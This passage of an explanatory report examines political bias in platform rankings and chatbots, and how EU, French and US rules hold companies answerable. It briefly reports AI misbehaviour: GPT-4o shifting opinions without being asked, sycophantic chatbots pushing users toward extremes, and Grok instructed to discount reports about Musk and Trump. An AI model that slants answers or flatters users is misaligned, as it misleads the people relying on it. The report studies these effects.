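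GPT-4o shifted readers' opinions by 0.1 points when nobody requested a slant, half as much as when the researchers asked for a liberal one. One reader in ten moving a single step on the scale would produce the same average shift. The shift is about as large as the effect of X's ranking on policy opinions (0.12 standard deviations), but the X experiment lasted seven weeks, while these participants answered straight after reading.

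The result is fragile. The ordinary version had no clear effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. The experiment covered only two events and one model, and Wikipedia may itself be slanted. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects were modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, which nobody has yet shown.

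Flattery is the other influence that ordinary chatbots exert, and the evidence on it is mixed. PsyPost describes experiments in which chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme, and people regarded those chatbots as unbiased. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people don't prefer more flattery, and that AI advice had a stronger depolarizing effect on those who use AI often. In any case, flattery pushes users further in the direction they already lean, so it could harden opinions across a country without helping any particular party. That makes it a poor tool for a company that wants to help a particular candidate.

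### Follow-up questions, rival models and corrections

Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, and 42% of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask them. A third ask a chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable. A resident who asks whether any study disagrees may well learn about one that the first answer left out. But she has to suspect an omission first, and she is asking the same system that left the study out.

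Some users do check elsewhere. In 27 countries, 4% of the public said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so that 4% is nearly half of chatbot news users. These figures are self-reported, and Agarwal and Sen's recordings of real searches are less encouraging.

Suspicion seems to protect people from a model's influence when they know which way it might lean. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could talk people out of economic misconceptions. It persuaded participants less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The warnings that failed in the autocomplete experiments were more general. Distrust also did harm in this study, because it made participants less likely to accept a correction.

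Competition between models is a stronger check on companies' influence than anything in search, where one company dominates. Anyone can put the same question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and a difference between the answers would expose an omission. The check is weaker for AI Overviews, which appear unrequested on the search engine most people already use. And if most large models share a mild lean, comparing them won't reveal it.

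Models can also correct false beliefs. Shu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which talking with a model reduced by about a fifth people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held. The effect lasted at least two months. Such conversations work through evidence, as political persuasion by chatbots does. The benefit depends on what the company has trained or told the model to treat as false. Almost everyone would accept a company's judgement that the Moon landing wasn't faked, but in February 2025, Grok's instructions applied the same kind of judgement to reports about Musk and Trump.

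## Which rules make companies answerable for their rankings?

xAI explained Grok's February 2025 instructions only after users had caught them, and it chose how much to explain. A company is answerable for its ranking when it no longer has that choice. Someone must be entitled to ask how the ranking works, the answer must contain enough information to judge it by, and a bad answer must cost the company something. Researchers with good data but no regulator behind them can only publish a paper and hope. A regulator that can impose fines but can't see the company's records won't know when to use them.

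The platform in the earlier example, which secretly halves the score of every political post, is a convenient test of the existing rules.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, goes furthest in making companies answerable for their rankings. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties took effect for X on 28 August 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaching any of the duties below.

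| Duty | Who can ask | What they can learn | Would it expose the halving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the main ranking criteria in the terms of service | Anyone | The criteria the company considers most important | Only if the company counts the rule as a main criterion |
| Offer a feed not based on profiling | Any user | Nothing, but they get a different order | No |
| Assess and reduce risks, including to elections and public debate | The Commission and a paid auditor | The company's own account, plus internal records if the Commission demands them | Only if the company reports it or the Commission looks |
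| Give researchers data | Researchers who qualify | Public posts and, since October 2025, some internal data | Probably, with internal data |

The terms of service must also explain why some criteria matter more than others, but they needn't give numbers. A platform could probably raise the value of a reply from 0.5 to 10 without changing its terms, even though that change reversed the order of the news report and the provocation in the first example.

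Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone will like or do. A chronological feed or a list of the country's most popular posts would satisfy the second duty. The company could halve the number of political posts in either one and still comply, because a rule that ignores who is reading isn't profiling.

The risk assessment is the duty that most directly addresses concerns about elections. Once a year, the company must list the harms its service could foreseeably cause, including harm to elections and public debate, consider how its ranking contributes to them, and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor, paid by the company, then checks its work. The weakness is that the company first assesses its own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, although it answers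 questions inside X. In one of them, X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", and in late 2025 and early 2026 people used Grok to make at least 23,000 such images.

The Act also gives individual authors the right to be told, with a reason, when a platform demotes their posts for breaking its rules. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X had breached this part of the Act by restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, without properly explaining why. This right wouldn't apply if a platform lowered all political posts, since it wouldn't be demoting them for breaking its rules.

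The Act does not prohibit a company from favouring a party. A company that did so would have to treat the effect on elections as a risk and reduce it, and the Commission could punish it for failing to do so. Whether that amounts to a ban depends on how the Commission uses its powers, and so far it has not decided a case about political ranking.

### How the Commission has used its powers

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
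|---|---|---|
| X: paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' data | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, which X has appealed |
| X: ranking system | December 2023, widened January 2026 | No published finding |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary finding in November 2026 |
| TikTok: Romanian election | December 2024 | No published finding |

The European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, against X. Twitter's blue checkmark had once meant that the company had confirmed who an account belonged to, but X sold it to any subscriber, which the Commission found deceptive. The Commission also found that X's archive of advertisements was too hard to search and that X had obstructed researchers.

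The case covered ranking because X also placed subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that the placement was paid for. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), readers would assume that a reply was at the top because other people had reacted to it. France's campaign-finance regulator had already barred candidates from using the boost in the six months before an election, on the grounds that it was undisclosed advertising. In its 2023 risk assessment, X accepted that some users might take a checkmark as proof of identity and give such accounts "undue influence over their civic beliefs".

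The evidence on researchers' access is worse for X. Until the spring of 2023, Twitter let thousands of academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. From August 2023 to May 2024, with the Act in force, X admitted 12 researchers and normally gave them a tenth of that amount for about six months. Three employees handled the applications alongside other work. They rejected people for being based outside the EU, which the Act doesn't allow, and asked applicants about their organisations' board members and "indirect" funding. One successful applicant had designed a narrow project that X would find impossible to refuse. X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would cover only misinformation about elections.

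The Commission argued that the maximum fine should depend on the turnover of everything Elon Musk controls, while X thought only its Irish subsidiary should count. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports that the final fine was lower than expected and wasn't based on the revenues of Musk's wider businesses. X had about 94.8 million monthly users in the EU, so the €120 million fine came to about €1.27 per user for breaches that had lasted at least 27 months. The digital-rights network EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) calls the fine proof that the law can have real consequences. It does prove that the Commission will fine a powerful company, but the amount is probably too small to deter one.

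The Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act in mid-July 2026. X promised free data for eligible researchers, faster decisions on applications, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers to collect public posts with their own software. X has six months to make the changes, which an outside auditor will check. In June, an advisory board of national regulators had told the Commission that the audit arrangements, and therefore the whole plan, were insufficient. The Commission "clarified several points" before accepting the plan, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Nobody will know whether researchers are getting the data until early 2027 at the earliest.

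X, its parent companies and Musk filed three challenges at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read the duty to researchers too broadly and ignored the novelty of the alleged offence. The second complaint looks weak, because the Commission reduced the fine on account of the law's novelty. The first matters far more, because if the court accepts it, companies could satisfy the Act by giving a few researchers limited access to data.

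The inquiry into X's ranking system began on the same day as the case that led to the fine. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents on its ranking system and recent changes to it, and to preserve records of future changes until the end of that year. Those documents may include the log that could settle whether X boosted Musk's posts in July 2024. On 26 January 2026 the Commission widened the inquiry to cover X's announced switch to Grok-based ranking, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission can order temporary measures while the inquiry continues. After three years it has published no conclusion about the ranking.

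### Romania's election and TikTok's feed

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. Romanian intelligence documents, which the president declassified, described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote. They also described influencers who had promoted him without labelling their videos as political advertising. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Eleven days later the European Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok's rules on political advertising and whether it had done enough to limit the risk of people manipulating its ranking system.

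People often cite Romania's 2024 presidential election as proof that a platform can swing a vote, but the accusation is that outsiders exploited TikTok's ranking, not that TikTok tilted it. Who was behind the campaign is also disputed. Romanian journalists reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. Nobody has measured how many votes the videos moved. Anger at the established parties could explain much of the result, and in the rerun of May 2025, from which Georgescu was barred, another far-right candidate won the first round before losing the runoff.

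Romania is a poor model of accountability. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. TikTok has faced no penalty, even though voters had to vote again. A regulator with a continuous record of TikTok's recommendations could have examined the surge as it happened, in time for the company to act on it.

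The Commission has shown that it can test a ranking system without the company's help. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation and body image. The finding concerns mental health, not political opinion. Officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based ranking (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

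The European Commission's investigators spent two and a half years building their testing system, obtained internal documents, and analysed around 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose legal videos that followed TikTok's own rules, to study the effect of seeing hundreds in a row. An official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button eventually stops working. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026), and can still contest them before any fine.

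The same method could record a flood of videos for one candidate, but deciding that this breaks the law would be harder. Psychiatrists can testify that endless self-harm videos are bad for vulnerable teenagers, but no profession can say how many videos about each party a feed should contain. To punish a political skew, the Commission would have to choose one of several baselines that researchers dispute, and the company would accuse the Commission of choosing the one that suited the governments in office.

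### The French criminal case

In France, the police are investigating X. The Paris prosecutor's office opened the investigation in January 2025 after two complaints, one of them from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament. Bothorel believed that X had changed its ranking system to narrow the range of views, without explaining its criteria, and that Musk was intervening personally.

In July 2025 prosecutors brought in the police and asked X for access to its ranking system and data. X refused, denied manipulating anything, and objected to one of the likely experts, David Chavalarias, who had co-written the crowdsourced audit of Twitter and led a campaign to help people leave X. Musk called the investigation "politically motivated".

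On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reports that by then the inquiry also covered sexual deepfakes, images of child abuse and Grok's denial of the Holocaust. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino for voluntary interviews on 20 April, but Musk didn't appear. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (Reuters, 2026) adds that prosecutors want the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In French law that step comes before any decision on a trial and isn't a finding of guilt.

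Judges can seize emails and question engineers, the best ways to discover why somebody changed a ranking. They can also punish individuals, whom a fine on a company may not affect. But French prosecutors are relying on offences such as interfering with a data-processing system, which legislators wrote with hackers in mind. It isn't clear that a company can illegally distort a system it owns. The judges could convict X over Grok's images without settling whether it skewed its feed, and many people would still take the conviction as proof that it had.

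### American law and American objections

US federal law doesn't require companies to state their ranking criteria, offer another feed, assess risks to elections or give researchers access to their data. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company lies to its users. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but courts disagree about how far it covers recommendations.

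Election law applies to companies only when they intend to help a candidate. In 2022 the Republican National Committee complained to the Federal Election Commission that Gmail was sending Republican fundraising emails to spam, which it considered an illegal gift to the Democrats. A university study had found that Gmail sent far more right-leaning than left-leaning campaign email to spam. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023 because Google had a commercial reason for its filter. A platform accused of biasing its feed could also claim a commercial reason, which would be hard to refute without access to its internal records.

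Members of Congress have tried to make companies more answerable for their rankings. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first proposed in 2019, would have required platforms to offer a feed that uses no personal data except what the user has knowingly provided for that purpose. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first proposed in 2021, would have given approved researchers access to company data. Neither has become law.

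Some states have gone further, though the Constitution's protection of editorial choices limits what they can require. California required platforms to report twice a year on how they moderate hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X sued, a federal appeals court sided with it in September 2024, and the state agreed in February 2025 to stop requiring those reports. Texas's 2021 law, known mainly for its ban on viewpoint discrimination, also requires platforms to publish how they promote content and use ranking algorithms. The Supreme Court didn't consider that requirement when it reviewed the law.

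A Minnesota law that took effect in July 2025 requires platforms to publish more useful information: how they judge the quality of posts, how they weigh users' reactions, and details of large product experiments. Such a rule would probably have covered Facebook's 2012 experiment on people's moods. New York and California have restricted personalised feeds for children, but those laws don't cover adults' political news.

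American politicians object to the European rules as censorship imposed on American companies, and the conservative Christian legal group ADF International (2026), which supports X's appeal, calls the Act "an EU censorship law". These critics can point to a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, sent Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. In it, Breton reminded Musk of X's duty to limit the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, but X could hardly ignore a warning from the man overseeing the investigation into the company.

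The December fine is a poor example of censorship, because X could have avoided it without removing or demoting any posts, by describing its checkmarks honestly, making its advertising archive searchable and giving researchers access to its data. The open-ended duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" deserves more suspicion, since a government could use it to pressure a platform that carries its opponents. So far, though, the Commission seems cautious, having spent three years investigating X's ranking without reaching a finding.

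American officials have also put pressure on the EU over its enforcement of the Act. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. In January 2026 the House Judiciary Committee published the full text of the decision against X, which the Commission had marked for restricted circulation, so outsiders can now check the Commission's reasoning. Vergnolle argues that the Grok inquiry will show whether the Commission can still enforce the Act under American pressure. If it backs down in a case about images of child abuse, it is unlikely to enforce the Act in a dispute about political ranking.

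### Would the proposed remedies work?

Publishing the ranking criteria does little for ordinary users. X explained its new checkmarks on a help page three clicks away from the feed, but more than half of the people in a survey that the Commission cites still misunderstood them. Published criteria are much more useful to people who check rankings for a living, as the gaps they found in X's code showed. They would be more useful still if companies had to publish weights and exceptions, date every change, and let an outsider confirm that the published version is the one in use. The law doesn't yet require this, though it would not be technically difficult.

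A chronological option lets people avoid algorithmic ranking, but only 24% of the people in the X experiment had chosen it. Switching the algorithm off also didn't undo its effects on those who had already used it. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources. The option is a weak protection against a rigged election because a company could still reach everyone who stayed with the default. It does give auditors a baseline, provided the company isn't adjusting that feed as well.

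The duty to offer a feed without profiling is also easy to enforce. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled that Meta had to let Dutch users choose such a feed and keep that choice, instead of switching them back to the profiled one. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, had brought the case shortly before a parliamentary election, and the judge threatened penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta appealed. Anyone with a phone could see the breach, which is why a small organisation could get a ruling within weeks, while the Commission needed two years to fine X.

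Warnings reduce the effect of biased search results, but in the experiments they worked properly only when they named the side the ranking favoured. A company secretly helping a candidate wouldn't write that warning, and few people would want a government office to write it. Labels make more sense for facts that nobody disputes, such as "This author pays for a higher position" or "Our staff promoted this video", which would have covered X's paid replies and TikTok's heated videos. Such labels would at least end the secrecy, though no experiment described here has tested whether they change what people believe.

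The reliability of an independent audit depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. The Act lets companies hire their own auditors. X cited an independent audit's conclusions in defending its advertising archive, but the Commission still found a breach. The TikTok inquiry suggests a better arrangement, in which a regulator runs its own tests, keeps the methods secret so that the company can't prepare for them, and demands internal documents to explain the results. The regulator could then detect a political tilt and investigate the motive. This process is slow and expensive, and a platform changes its ranking many times in two and a half years, so it would have to run continuously to be useful in an election.

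Giving researchers access to company data has the best prospects of showing how rankings affect public opinion, provided companies don't decide who gets it. X's treatment of applicants shows the risk of leaving that decision to companies, and Meta's 2020 studies show that even willing cooperation can leave out something as important as 63 emergency changes. Since 29 October 2025, researchers who study risks in the EU have been able to ask a national regulator to approve their requests for internal data. The Commission's examples of such data include the results of companies' own tests of new features. Tests run before a launch are often better experiments on a change's political effects than any outsider could run. The data wouldn't fully reveal companies' motives, and researchers can't issue fines, so the regulator still has to act on their findings.

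The most radical proposal is to take ranking away from the platforms and let users choose a ranking system from someone else, such as a newspaper, university or church. No single company could then bias everyone's feed, and users who caught a provider manipulating its ranking would switch to a rival. The state would also not have to judge anyone's ranking. Bluesky already works this way, and the experiments with browser extensions showed that outsiders can reorder the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X.

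In those experiments, the five alternative rankings reduced hostility between parties only slightly, and people liked their feeds a little less. An outside provider would also need data about what users and their friends read, which creates a privacy problem. Most people keep the default, so the platform would continue to rank for the majority unless the law made everyone choose. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires social media companies to let users move their data and connect with other services, which could help outside providers start. But a platform can still break an extension by changing its website, or shut off its authors' accounts. Unless the law also protects outside providers from that, they would need the permission of the company whose power they are supposed to limit.
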